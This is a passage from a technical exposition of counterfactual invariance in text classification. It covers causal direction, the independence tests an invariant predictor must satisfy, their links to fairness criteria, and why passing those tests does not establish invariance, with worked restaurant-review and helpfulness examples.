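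The condition allows the cue to be highly informative about the label. In the restaurant data, cuisine matches sentiment 95% of the time, yet the association is purely spurious because the review gives no further information about sentiment once the cuisine and the content word are known. Veitch and colleagues built a similar case from real clothing reviews by adding one suffix to very common words such as "the" when Z = 1 and another when Z = 0. They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix was associated with the review's score. Since "the" carries almost no information about the score, the suffix helps predict the score only through Z.

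The helpfulness example fails the condition if length matters to voters, because among equally enthusiastic reviews on the same topic, the longer ones would still get more votes. The vindaloo example fails too, because the word identifies a satisfied customer even when we know the restaurant is Indian. In both cases, the shared part carries information about the label that is not in the cue or the cue-free part.

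### Telling the direction from how the data were collected

Whether a task is causal or anticausal depends on the label as well as the text, so the same text can be used in both kinds of task. Veitch and colleagues used Amazon clothing reviews to predict helpfulness votes, which is a causal task because the text affects how shoppers vote. They also used the reviews to predict whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag, which is an anticausal task because the kind of product affects what reviewers write.

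Jin and colleagues give a practical rule for deciding whether the text or the label is the cause. If the text came first and someone based the label on it, the text is the cause. If the label came first and someone based the text on it, the label is the cause. Order alone does not establish causation. For example, if one person rates a film and another, who never sees the rating, later writes a plot summary, the rating did not influence the summary. Any association between them must come from something else, such as the film.

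A task is causal if rewriting the text could lead the annotator to choose a different label, but changing the label afterwards would not change the text.

| Task | What came first | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | The article | Causal |
| Marking the grammatical structure of a sentence | The sentence | Causal |
| Identifying an attribute of the author | The attribute | Anticausal |
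| Classifying intent, when the writer states it before writing | The intent | Anticausal |
| Classifying intent, when other people annotate the text | The text | Causal |
| Answering questions in SQuAD, where annotators wrote questions about a chosen passage | The answer | Anticausal |
| Answering questions in Natural Questions, which starts from search queries | The question | Causal |

The last two rows show that a task's name is not enough to identify its causal direction. Both datasets pair questions with answers, and researchers often combine such datasets without regard to direction. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the direction when collecting data, either for the whole dataset or for each example. The instructions to annotators can also determine the direction. In one widely used inference dataset, annotators received the label and wrote a sentence to fit it, which makes the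 task anticausal.

When nobody recorded how the text and its label were produced, researchers choose the causal direction that seems natural, and their choices can look arbitrary. Grunenwald and colleagues treat a news article's topic as an effect of its text, because the content determines the category, but treat a film's genre as a cause of its plot description, because the genre shapes the vocabulary and style. Yet a reporter sent to cover a football match also has a topic before writing, so the topic can be a cause of the text there too. The two cases differ clearly only if an editor assigned the article's topic after reading it, while the film had its genre before anyone described it.

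### Sentiment and other unclear cases

Sentiment is the standard example of an anticausal task, and Jin and colleagues classify it that way when the goal is to recover the feeling that led someone to write a review. Eisenstein calls the direction of causation "vexed". The writer may have had the label in mind, which would make the text its effect, or what matters may be that an annotator has to read the text to choose a label, whatever the writer intended. His pizza example treats the text as the cause. If the label is the cause, he suggests restating invariance as a requirement on the text, so that forcing the sentiment to be positive or negative should not change how likely the reviewer is to mention pizza.

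*Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a review and its rating can be produced. A customer may choose the rating first and then write the review to justify it, which makes predicting the rating from the review anticausal. A customer may instead describe the meal, weigh its good and bad points, and then choose a rating, which makes the prediction causal. The prediction is also causal if an annotator infers the rating from the finished review.

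Existing datasets don't record whether the review or the rating came first. A year later, the same group tried to infer the order in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024), using a finding from psychology that people's memory of an experience depends heavily on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review. If the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the review came first. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first. By this measure, the review came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

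If that is right, a single dataset mixes both directions in nearly equal parts, and neither graph fits all of it. The evidence is weak, though, because Lyu and colleagues had no reviewers' accounts to check the classification against, and a measure unrelated to direction could also produce splits near 50%.

When a third party assigns a sentiment label, the appropriate causal graph depends on whether the label is meant to record the reviewer's opinion or the annotator's reading of the text. The opinion influences the text, and the text influences the annotation. If the target is the opinion and annotators almost always recover it, their labels can stand in for it, and the anticausal graph is a reasonable approximation. If the target is how readers take the text, the label is an effect of the text. Feder and colleagues give content moderation as an example of this second case. When annotators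 mark a sarcastic review as positive, the label correctly records their reading but misrecords the reviewer's opinion.

### What the graphs assume about the rest of the text

An annotated task may not fit the causal-direction graph even if it is called causal-direction. Suppose an annotator labels each restaurant review by its content word C alone, so that the label is C. The text then determines the label, and the cuisine still has no influence on C. But the reviewer's opinion influences C and is associated with cuisine, so 86% of the reviews of Indian restaurants contain praise, compared with 14% of the reviews of Mexican ones. The cue-free part of the text is therefore strongly associated with the cue.

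Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They require the cue and the part of the text it does not influence to be statistically related only through the routes drawn in the graph. In the anticausal graph, the two can be related through the label, as they are in the original restaurant data, but they must be independent once the label is known. In the causal-direction graph, they must be independent unless selection relates them. The independences that an invariant predictor must satisfy follow from these requirements, which do not hold if the cue and the cue-free text have a common cause.

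Such common causes are easy to find, and the example of books may contain one. If books attract more positive reviews, words about plots and characters will be more common in positive reviews, even though sentiment did not cause them. The type of product then affects the cue-free text as well as the cue and the votes. In their experiment on helpfulness, Veitch and colleagues used only reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and set the strength of the association themselves. They counted a review as helpful if its votes exceeded a threshold, which differed between reviews with high and low star ratings. The recorded label therefore depends directly on the star rating, which is the proxy for the cue. This dependence resembles measurement error more than a common cause.

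Anthis and Veitch analyze one case that departs from the two graphs. A bank may have data only on people who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of a protected characteristic such as race. This selection links the characteristic to the financial records used for prediction, and Anthis and Veitch derive a different condition for it. Using the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues despite such a link errs on the side of caution, because a method that forces predictions to be unrelated to the cue will also discard text that the cue never influenced.

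## The independences an invariant predictor must satisfy

No dataset contains both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review, so nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly. But Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor must be statistically independent of the cue, either across the whole dataset or among examples with the same label, depending on the causal graph. Anyone whose dataset records the cue, or a proxy for it, can check for this independence.

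| Task | Source of the association between label and cue | Independence signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |
| Causal direction | Confounding, no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal direction | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y |

For a binary predictor and a binary cue Z, f(X) ⊥ Z means that the predictor outputs 1 equally often for both values of the cue. A marginal test checks this across all examples, while a conditional test checks it separately among examples with Y = 1 and examples with Y = 0. A predictor that fails the right test is not invariant, but one that passes may still change its output when the cue changes.

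### Reading independence from a graph

An invariant predictor depends only on the cue-free part of the text. If that part is independent of the cue, so is the prediction. The proof therefore only has to show when the cue-free part is independent of the cue, which follows from a rule called d-separation.

To apply the rule, trace every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path carries association only if it is open at every variable along it:

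- **Chain (A → B → C) or fork (A ← B → C).** The path is open at B, and conditioning on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B, closes it.
- **Collider (A → B ← C).** The path is closed at B, and conditioning on B, or on anything B influences, opens it.

If every path between the two variables is closed, they are independent. The word "vindaloo" was a collider. Sentiment and cuisine both influenced it, so they became associated among reviews without the word.

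### Anticausal tasks

In an anticausal task, the label influences the cue-free part, so every path from that part to the cue first goes back to the label. If a common cause U links label and cue, the path is

cue-free part ← Y ← U → Z.

If selection S links them, it is

cue-free part ← Y → S ← Z,

which is open at S because the dataset contains only selected cases. Conditioning on Y closes both paths. A further path runs through the shared part of the text, but it is closed there because arrows from Y and Z collide. So f(X) ⊥ Z given Y. The log-odds formula from Matton and colleagues relies on the same independence.

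In the restaurant data, the invariant predictor is f = C, which outputs 1 for praise. It outputs 1 at a rate of 0.86 for Indian restaurants and 0.14 for Mexican ones, so a marginal test would reject it even though it ignores cuisine. But among positive reviews the rate is 0.9 for both cuisines, and among negative reviews it is 0.1 for both. The overall gap exists only because a larger share of the Indian restaurants' reviewers are satisfied. A perfect classifier would show a larger gap, 0.95 against 0.05.

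The marginal test can also accept a predictor that depends heavily on the cue. One such predictor outputs 1 for praise of an Indian restaurant or a complaint about a Mexican one. It passes because it outputs 1 for 86% of the reviews of each cuisine. Yet changing the cuisine always changes its prediction, and it is right only half the time. The conditional test rejects it because, among positive reviews, it outputs 1 for 90% of the Indian ones and 10% of the Mexican ones.

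### Causal-direction tasks with confounding

When the text influences the label, the arrows meet at Y. The paths from the cue-free part to the cue are

cue-free part → Y ← U → Z and cue-free part → Y ← shared part ← Z.

Both paths are closed at Y as long as we do not condition on Y, so f(X) ⊥ Z. Comparing only examples with the same label would condition on Y and open both paths.

For example, let the label Y be whether readers vote a review helpful. Let C = 1 if the review contains useful detail, and U = 1 if the product is a book. C and U are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. Book reviews are always positive and other reviews always negative, so the sentiment Z equals U. Book buyers vote every review helpful, while other shoppers vote only those with useful detail helpful, so Y = 1 if C or U is 1. The predictor f = C is invariant to sentiment, and it outputs 1 for half of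 the positive reviews and half of the negative ones.

Among reviews that readers found helpful, however, its rate is 0.5 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones, because a negative review in this dataset could get helpful votes only by giving useful detail. The conditional test would therefore reject the invariant predictor.

It would accept a predictor that outputs 1 if the review has useful detail or is positive. This predictor always matches the label in the data, so its output never varies among examples with the same label. But changing the sentiment of any review without useful detail changes the prediction.

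| Data | Predictor outputs 1 for | Cue edits that change the prediction | Rate for Z = 1 and Z = 0 | Rate for Z = 1 and Z = 0, given Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (anticausal) | Praise | 0% | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Restaurants (anticausal) | Praise of Indian or complaint about Mexican | 100% | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Helpfulness (causal, confounded) | Useful detail | 0% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
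| Helpfulness (causal, confounded) | Useful detail or positive sentiment | 50% | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |

In both datasets, the wrong test rejects the predictor that ignores the cue and accepts one that uses it.

Requiring both independences does not solve the problem. Suppose a predictor for the restaurant data passes the conditional test, outputting 1 for a share r₁ of positive reviews and r₀ of negative ones, whatever the cuisine. It outputs 1 for a share 0.95r₁ + 0.05r₀ of reviews of Indian restaurants and 0.05r₁ + 0.95r₀ of reviews of Mexican ones. The other independence requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if r₁ = r₀, and then the prediction carries no information about the label.

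### Causal-direction tasks with selection

Selection on label and cue opens the path

cue-free part → Y → S ← Z.

Conditioning on Y closes this path, but it also opens any path on which arrows collide at Y. One such path runs through a common cause of the label and the cue, which is why the theorem excludes confounding. Another runs through the shared part of the text, and requiring the association to be purely spurious is meant to exclude it.

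Suppose readers mark as helpful 90% of the reviews with useful detail and 10% of the rest, regardless of sentiment. The dataset includes every review whose helpfulness rating matches its sentiment (helpful and positive, or unhelpful and negative) and one in 19 of the others. The frequencies are then the same as in the restaurant data, with useful detail in place of praise and sentiment in place of cuisine. The invariant predictor again passes the conditional test and fails the marginal one.

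Taken literally, though, the purely spurious condition fails to exclude one problem. Suppose readers vote for a review if it has useful detail or a positive tone, and the tone always matches the sentiment Z. Once we know Z, we know the tone, so the rest of the text adds no information about the votes and the condition holds. But the invariant predictor's rates among helpful reviews are again 0.5 and 1, because sentiment now influences the votes just as the type of product did before.

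*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing models on data from mixed sources, restates the theorem with the added requirement Y(z) = Y(z′), meaning that changing the cue would not change the label. This excludes the tone example. But the restatement leaves out the ban on confounding, which is still necessary because the conditional independence fails in the book example even though sentiment has no influence on the votes there. Requiring both Y(z) = Y(z′) and no confounding guarantees the result.

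If a causal-direction task has both confounding and selection, neither independence holds in general, because selection opens a path when we don't condition on the label and confounding opens one when we do.

### Several cues in one dataset

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended this analysis to images with several cues. In one of their datasets of handwritten digits, color correlates with the label but rotation does not. In their basic graph, the image features that cause the label are independent of a confounded cue. If the label generates a cue, or selection links the two, the features are independent of that cue only conditional on the label. For a cue unrelated to the label, both independences hold. They conclude that no single independence condition is right for every dataset, and one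 dataset may need different conditions for different cues.

We can sometimes tell from data which condition applies. Suppose the examples come from several domains E, such as hospitals, and the features that cause the label are equally common in each. Suppose also that the dataset records every cue and that all cues associated with the label have the same kind of link to it. Then, in Kaur and colleagues' graph, Y ⊥ E given Z indicates selection. If that independence fails but X ⊥ E given Z and Y, the label generates the cue. If both fail, the link is confounding. These checks don't work when the causal features are more common in some domains than in others, so someone who knows how the data were generated has to determine which condition applies.

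### The link to fairness criteria

Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already studied the same conditions, where the cue is a protected attribute such as race or sex. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a predictor as counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have had the same distribution had that person belonged to another group. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that this definition is equivalent to that of Veitch and colleagues.

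Hiding the attribute from a model does not guarantee that its predictions are counterfactually fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear version of the example, a model that uses both race and color is counterfactually fair, because adjusting for race isolates the part of the preference for red that reflects aggression.

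The two independence signatures are also established fairness criteria. Demographic parity is f(X) ⊥ Z, so a lender that satisfies it approves the same share of each group. Equalised odds is f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, so the lender approves the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would not. The two criteria usually conflict, and researchers have long disagreed about which to use. The theorem gives an answer for anyone whose goal is counterfactual fairness, because the causal graph determines which criterion the predictor must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether counterfactual fairness is the right ethical goal.

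Anthis and Veitch add calibration, Y ⊥ Z given f(X), which requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group. It applies when selection depends on the protected attribute and the predictors, as with the bank whose customers chose it partly because of their finances. They illustrated this with census data on income, adding a simulated protected attribute and three kinds of bias in turn. For each bias, they trained a counterfactually fair predictor and measured the gap between groups on each criterion.

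| Source of bias | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equalised odds | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error in the label | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Each predictor satisfies the criterion that matches its source of bias and violates the other two, so an auditor using the wrong criterion would have called a counterfactually fair predictor unfair.

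Silva (2024) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that whether counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity depends on the causal graph, contrary to other researchers' claims that the two are essentially the same. The implication can fail when a predictor uses variables that come before the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race. If a person's race is protected but their mother's is not, a predictor that uses the mother's race is counterfactually fair, because changing the person's race would not change their mother's, but its predictions will still differ greatly between racial groups. Kusner and colleagues attribute such cases to the choice of protected attributes and recommend protecting the mother's race as well.

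### Other graphs

The mother's race is a cause of the protected attribute and also an input to the predictor. This is the kind of link between the cue and the cue-free part that the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues rule out. Fawkes and Evans give a result that covers such cases, using what statisticians call a valid adjustment set. This is a set of variables S that lets us calculate the effect of an intervention on the cue from ordinary data:

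P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σₛ P(f(X) = y | S = s, Z = z) P(S = s).

If f is invariant, then f(X) ⊥ Z given S for every valid adjustment set S. The proof compares cases that have the same s but different cues:

P(f(X) = y | s, z′)
= P(f(X(z′)) = y | s, z′)
= P(f(X(z′)) = y | s, z)
= P(f(X(z)) = y | s, z)
= P(f(X) = y | s, z).

The first and last steps hold because the text we observe when the cue is z is X(z). The second step uses the adjustment set: among cases with the same s, the cue a text actually had is independent of what the prediction would be if the cue were z′. The third step uses invariance. This argument does not need a separate cue-free part of the text, so it also works for cues that are not discrete.

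We can find an adjustment set S from the graph. S must block every path between the cue and the prediction except the directed paths from the cue to the prediction, and it must not contain anything influenced by a variable on those directed paths. In an anticausal task, the label meets both requirements, so S = {Y}, which gives the conditional test. In a causal-direction task with confounding, the paths that S must block are already blocked at Y, so S can be empty, which gives the marginal test.

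The rule also covers a case that the original theorem could not. Suppose product type influences both the sentiment of a review and its cue-free words. Half the reviews are of books. Of these, 80% are positive and, independently, 80% mention a plot. For other products, both figures are 20%. A predictor that outputs 1 only when a review mentions a plot is invariant to sentiment, but it outputs 1 for 68% of positive reviews and 32% of negative ones. Product type is a valid adjustment set, and the difference disappears within each type. The predictor outputs 1 for 80% of book reviews and 20% of other reviews, regardless of sentiment. However, someone has to know about this common cause and record it.

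### A criterion for continuous variables

When the label and cue are both yes-or-no, these tests only require comparing a few rates. If the adjustment set contains a continuous variable such as age, few cases share exactly the same value, so there are no groups to compare.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a measure that Park and Muandet (2020) introduced in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. A kernel can represent a whole distribution as a single point μ in an abstract space by averaging similarities over the distribution. If V stands for the variables that the prediction should be independent of, the criterion is

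HSCIC(f, V | S = s) = ‖ μ(f, V | s) − μ(f | s) ⊗ μ(V | s) ‖.

The first term represents the joint distribution of f and V among cases with S = s. The second represents what that distribution would be if f and V were independent. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the distance between them is zero for almost every s exactly when f and V are independent given S.

In the restaurant data, praise and an Indian restaurant occur together in 43% of reviews, whereas independence would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Among positive reviews they occur together in 85.5%, which matches the 0.9 × 0.95 that independence would give. For continuous variables, Quinzan and colleagues estimate the terms by regression, which uses information from cases with similar values of S. This takes a lot of computation on large datasets, and *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a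 measure for the same purpose that needs less computation.

Quinzan and colleagues also go beyond independence from the cue, requiring the prediction to be independent of the cue and other observed variables together, given S. They prove that this condition is sufficient for a weaker, distributional form of counterfactual invariance. The proof assumes that, once we know a variable's causes, each of its values corresponds to only one state of the unobserved background circumstances. The 2024 version of *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* points out that this assumption holds in the widely used models in which a variable equals a function of its causes plus noise. Applying the result to the two text graphs also requires assuming no confounding between label and cue.

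The stronger requirement restricts the predictor severely. In an experiment with images of simple shapes, the cue was the horizontal position of the shape, and S consisted of its type and vertical position. The prediction had to be independent of horizontal position, scale, color and orientation together, given S. If a predictor uses no other variables, it can meet the requirement exactly only by depending on S alone, even if scale would improve its predictions and is unaffected by horizontal position. Quinzan and colleagues found that forcing the measure to zero usually reduces accuracy too much to be useful, so they reduce the measure during training and let the user decide how much accuracy to give up.

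## Why satisfying the independences does not establish invariance

A predictor can pass the right independence test and still change its prediction when the cue changes. Suppose each review in the restaurant data contains two content words, C₁ and C₂, instead of one. Each word matches the reviewer's sentiment with probability 0.9, and given the sentiment, the words are independent of each other and of the cuisine. A predictor outputs C₁ for reviews of Indian restaurants and C₂ for reviews of Mexican ones. It outputs 1 for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, whatever the cuisine, so it passes the conditional test, the right one for an anticausal task. But changing the cuisine changes its prediction whenever the two words disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of reviews.

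The test misses these changes because they cancel out. If every positive review of a Mexican restaurant became a review of an Indian one, 9% of the predictions would go from 1 to 0 and another 9% from 0 to 1, and the overall rate would stay at 90%.

### Three versions of the definition

Fawkes and Evans compare three versions of counterfactual invariance. Let R be an outcome, such as a model's prediction, and let R(z) be the value R would have had if the cue had been z.

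| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Almost sure | R(z) = R(z′) in every individual case, apart from exceptions with probability zero |
| Distributional, given some variables W | Among cases with the same W and the same actual cue, R(z) and R(z′) have the same distribution |
| Functional | f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) in every individual case, apart from exceptions with probability zero |

The functional version is the original definition of Veitch and colleagues, and it amounts to almost sure invariance of the prediction f(X). Almost sure invariance implies distributional invariance, but distributional invariance does not imply almost sure invariance. Fawkes and Evans show this with the exclusive-or function, which is the coin model from the first section, where R is 1 exactly when Z differs from a hidden fair coin U. Changing Z flips every individual outcome but leaves the distribution of R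 unchanged.

The two versions coincide if W includes the outcome itself. Given Z = 0 and R = 1, U must be 1, so R would have been 0 under Z = 1, and the distributions no longer match. Conditioning on the whole text X has the same effect, because X determines f(X). The counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues conditions on everything the predictor uses, so it is as strict as the definition for individual cases.

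This strictness also depends on holding the hidden circumstances fixed. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) relax that requirement in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their example, a model predicts a student's grade from coursework, which depends on ability, gender and chance events such as a distracting neighbour. To imagine the student with another gender, they keep the student's ability but draw new chance events. Counterfactual fairness then means that, among students of equal ability, predictions have the same distribution for each gender. Ordinary data can establish this if ability can be inferred from coursework and gender, as they assume. But an individual student's predicted grade may still differ between the actual and imagined genders.

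Fawkes and Evans similarly prove that, for any valid adjustment set S, independence given S is equivalent to distributional invariance given S. The two-word predictor therefore does have a form of invariance, given the label. The equivalence fails if W contains a variable that the cue influences and the outcome depends on, such as the text, and the functional version requires W to contain such a variable.

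A distributional definition is natural for language models that write free text, because the same prompt can produce different responses. Demir and colleagues require a response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone to be about equally likely under both versions of a prompt. Their main training objectives only bring the average rewards of the two sets of responses closer together, which is an even weaker requirement.

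### An example with two variables

A minimal example from Fawkes and Evans shows how much an independence leaves undetermined. A binary cue Z influences a binary outcome R, and nothing else is involved. In each case, hidden circumstances fix how R would respond to the two values of Z, which gives four possible response patterns. Suppose R = 0 half the time for each value of Z, so that R and Z are independent. If q is the share of cases in which R would be 0 whatever the value of Z, then q determines the other three shares.

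| How R responds to the cue | Share of cases | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | q | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Always 1 | q | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Same as Z | 0.5 − q | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Opposite of Z | 0.5 − q | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Unaffected by the cue** | **2q** | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |

When Z = 0, R is 0 in the "always 0" and "same as Z" cases, whose probabilities add up to q + (0.5 − q) = 0.5. When Z = 1, R is 0 in the "always 0" and "opposite of Z" cases, whose probabilities also add up to 0.5. Since q cancels in both sums, every value of q from 0 to 0.5 fits the data equally well, and the probability that the cue makes no difference could be anything from 0 to 1. The column for q = 0 is the exclusive-or model.

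A randomised experiment on Z would not help, because R would still be 0 half the time in each arm. The missing quantity is the joint probability of the outcomes R(0) and R(1). Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, note that experiments cannot identify it without additional assumptions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a continuous version of this problem for models that predict the results of actions. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, an outcome that equals U under one action might equal U or 1 − U under another. Both possibilities give the same distributions, so more data or a larger model would not help distinguish them.

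The rates can narrow the range, though. If R were 0 in 90% of cases for both values of Z, at most 10% of cases could follow Z and at most 10% could oppose it, so at least 80% would be unaffected. Similarly, if a classifier in an anticausal task is right with probability a for every combination of label and cue, a cue edit can change at most 2(1 − a) of its predictions, because at least one of two differing predictions must be wrong. This limit is 20% for the two-word predictor, close to the actual 18%, and 2% for a classifier that is 99% accurate in every group.

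### The general results

Fawkes and Evans extend the example in three steps. They first show that no set of independences bounds the probability that the cue leaves the outcome unchanged. To prove this, they add any number of independently generated variables to the two-variable model. The larger model satisfies every independence that could be required, yet q can take any value from 0 to 0.5. The same holds for binary predictors, unless they are constant.

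The second result is that, if all variables are discrete, the invariant models have measure zero among those that satisfy the independences, meaning that they take up no volume. A discrete model has finitely many ways of responding to its inputs, and a list of their probabilities describes it completely. Each independence is a polynomial equation in these probabilities. Exact invariance adds one more equation, which sets the total probability of the responses in which the cue makes a difference to zero. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Since some models satisfy the independences without being invariant, the invariant ones must take up no volume. In the two-variable example, they are the single point q = 0.5 on a line of possibilities.

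The third result is that in almost all discrete models, invariant functions use only variables that the cue does not influence. If a function f depends on a variable D that the cue influences, then there are two values of D for which f gives different outputs when the other variables stay fixed. In a model where changing the cue switches D between those two values, f is not invariant, so by the polynomial argument it is invariant in almost no model. Since there are only finitely many functions of discrete variables, almost every model rules out all such functions at once. If the cue influences every variable, only constant functions are invariant in almost all of these models.

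Exceptions exist but are fragile, as one of Fawkes and Evans's examples shows. Suppose X is 0 or 1 at random, and setting the cue to 1 adds 2 to X. The cue influences X but never changes whether X is even, so a function that checks for evenness is invariant. If the cue added 1 instead of 2 in a tiny share of cases, the function would no longer be exactly invariant.

Whether the restaurant example counts as such an exception depends on how we describe it. If C and Z are separate variables, the cue does not influence C, and f = C is an ordinary invariant function. If the text is a single variable with four possible values, the cue influences it, and f = C is invariant only because changing the cuisine never changes the praise. For real text, changing the cuisine would have to leave everything the predictor uses unchanged.

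The consequences are most serious for fairness, where many researchers have argued that attributes such as race influence almost everything recorded about a person. Fawkes and Evans suggest that, in that case, the only counterfactually fair predictors may be constant ones.

### Assumptions that would close the gap

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva gives a counterexample. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and a predictor outputs how many standard deviations a person's score is above their own group's average. The predictor satisfies demographic parity because its output has the same distribution in both groups.

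If someone one standard deviation above average had belonged to the other group, their prediction would have had mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between their two potential test scores. The prediction would have been the same if ρ = 1, and as uncertain as for someone whose score we don't know if ρ = 0. Nobody has a score in both groups, so no one can estimate ρ from data. Analysts often set ρ to 1 without saying so, by writing the score as a group effect plus one personal term that stays the same in either group. The linear version of the red-car example from Kusner and colleagues does this. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions of this kind.

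Monotonicity is another such assumption. Under it, changing the cue from 0 to 1 can move the outcome in only one direction. In the two-variable example, this rules out the "opposite of Z" cases, so 0.5 − q must be zero and the independence implies full invariance. According to *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), researchers who identify counterfactuals do so mainly with constraints like this one. But no trial can measure the share of "opposite" cases, as *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) points out, so the assumption needs support from knowledge of the subject.

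We sometimes know whether monotonicity holds for a classifier. If a model adds up a fixed weight for each word, exchanging "Mexican" for "Indian" moves every review's score in the same direction, so monotonicity holds. It isn't guaranteed for a neural network, and the two-word predictor violates it.

*Counterfactual World Models* uses physics to supply the missing structure. If a hidden current pushes a boat by roughly the same amount on any heading, we can roughly estimate where the boat would have ended up on another heading by adding the average difference in position between the two headings to its actual position. In four simulated environments, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction fails when the hidden factor changes how strongly the action works, as a worn motor does. For reviews, the equivalent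 assumption would be that enthusiasm changes the length and tone of every reviewer's writing by the same amount, which is hard to believe.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that ordinary data combined with data from two further environments can also identify counterfactuals under certain conditions, one of which is that the hidden causes can be recovered exactly from the observed variables.

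Researchers who don't want to make such assumptions can calculate a range instead. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, do this for measures of fairness in criminal risk scores. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that, for discrete variables with any number of values, a set of formulas gives the narrowest ranges that experimental and observational data alone allow. Even the narrowest range can be useless, as in the two-variable example, where it runs from 0 to 1.

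### What the independences are still good for

Veitch and colleagues had already called their signature necessary but not sufficient for invariance, for two reasons. First, invariance is a condition on individual cases, while the signature only constrains distributions. Second, a prediction can be independent of the cue in the data even when the cue affects it, because some values of the cue may never occur there. For example, a classifier might treat Indian and Mexican restaurants alike but mark down Thai ones, and a dataset without Thai restaurants would not show this. An omitted common cause of the cue and the text can also hide the effect.

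Veitch and colleagues also report that enforcing the matching independence made predictions less sensitive to edits. That doesn't contradict Fawkes and Evans, whose results concern what follows from the independence alone. A plausible explanation is that a network can usually lower the penalty most easily by using the cue less, and little in training favors responses to the cue that cancel exactly. But Veitch and colleagues could confirm the improvement only because they had edited texts to test it on.

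The measure-zero results are a weaker objection than they may seem. They describe models whose probabilities are picked at random, but people design and train classifiers for a purpose and can deliberately make them invariant. Matton and colleagues do this by averaging predictions over versions of a text with different cues. The results also concern exact invariance, so a predictor that responds to the cue once in a million cases counts as a failure. The lack of any bound is a more serious problem because it also applies to approximate invariance.

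Independence can also be useful without invariance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* shows that if predictions are independent of the cue given the label, their error rate stays the same when the association between label and cue changes. The two-word predictor is right 90% of the time regardless of what share of the positive reviews are of Indian restaurants. That may be enough for someone who cares only about overall accuracy, but not for a restaurant owner whose review would have been classified differently if the restaurant served another cuisine.

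Work on reward models shows how easily independence is confused with counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalise dependence between a response's score and features such as its length. They describe independence as "merely a necessary condition" but also say that their method enforces counterfactual invariance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls its reward model "nearly invariant" to length because the average score hardly varies across groups of responses of different lengths. Equal averages are weaker evidence of invariance than independence is, because lengthening a response could raise some scores and lower others by the same amount.

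### Evidence from edited pairs

Some critics have argued that claims about individual counterfactuals are not scientific. Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who called them metaphysical because no experiment could refute some of their implications. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, trace the difficulty to the physical constraint that a person or object can go through a given process only once.

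A classifier is not subject to that constraint, because anyone can run it on two versions of the same text. Running the two-word predictor on pairs that differ only in cuisine would show that 18% of its predictions change, which the independence test did not detect. If 300 randomly chosen pairs showed no change, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Observational data cannot provide this kind of evidence. Veitch and colleagues note that training on such pairs avoids the gap between independence and invariance.

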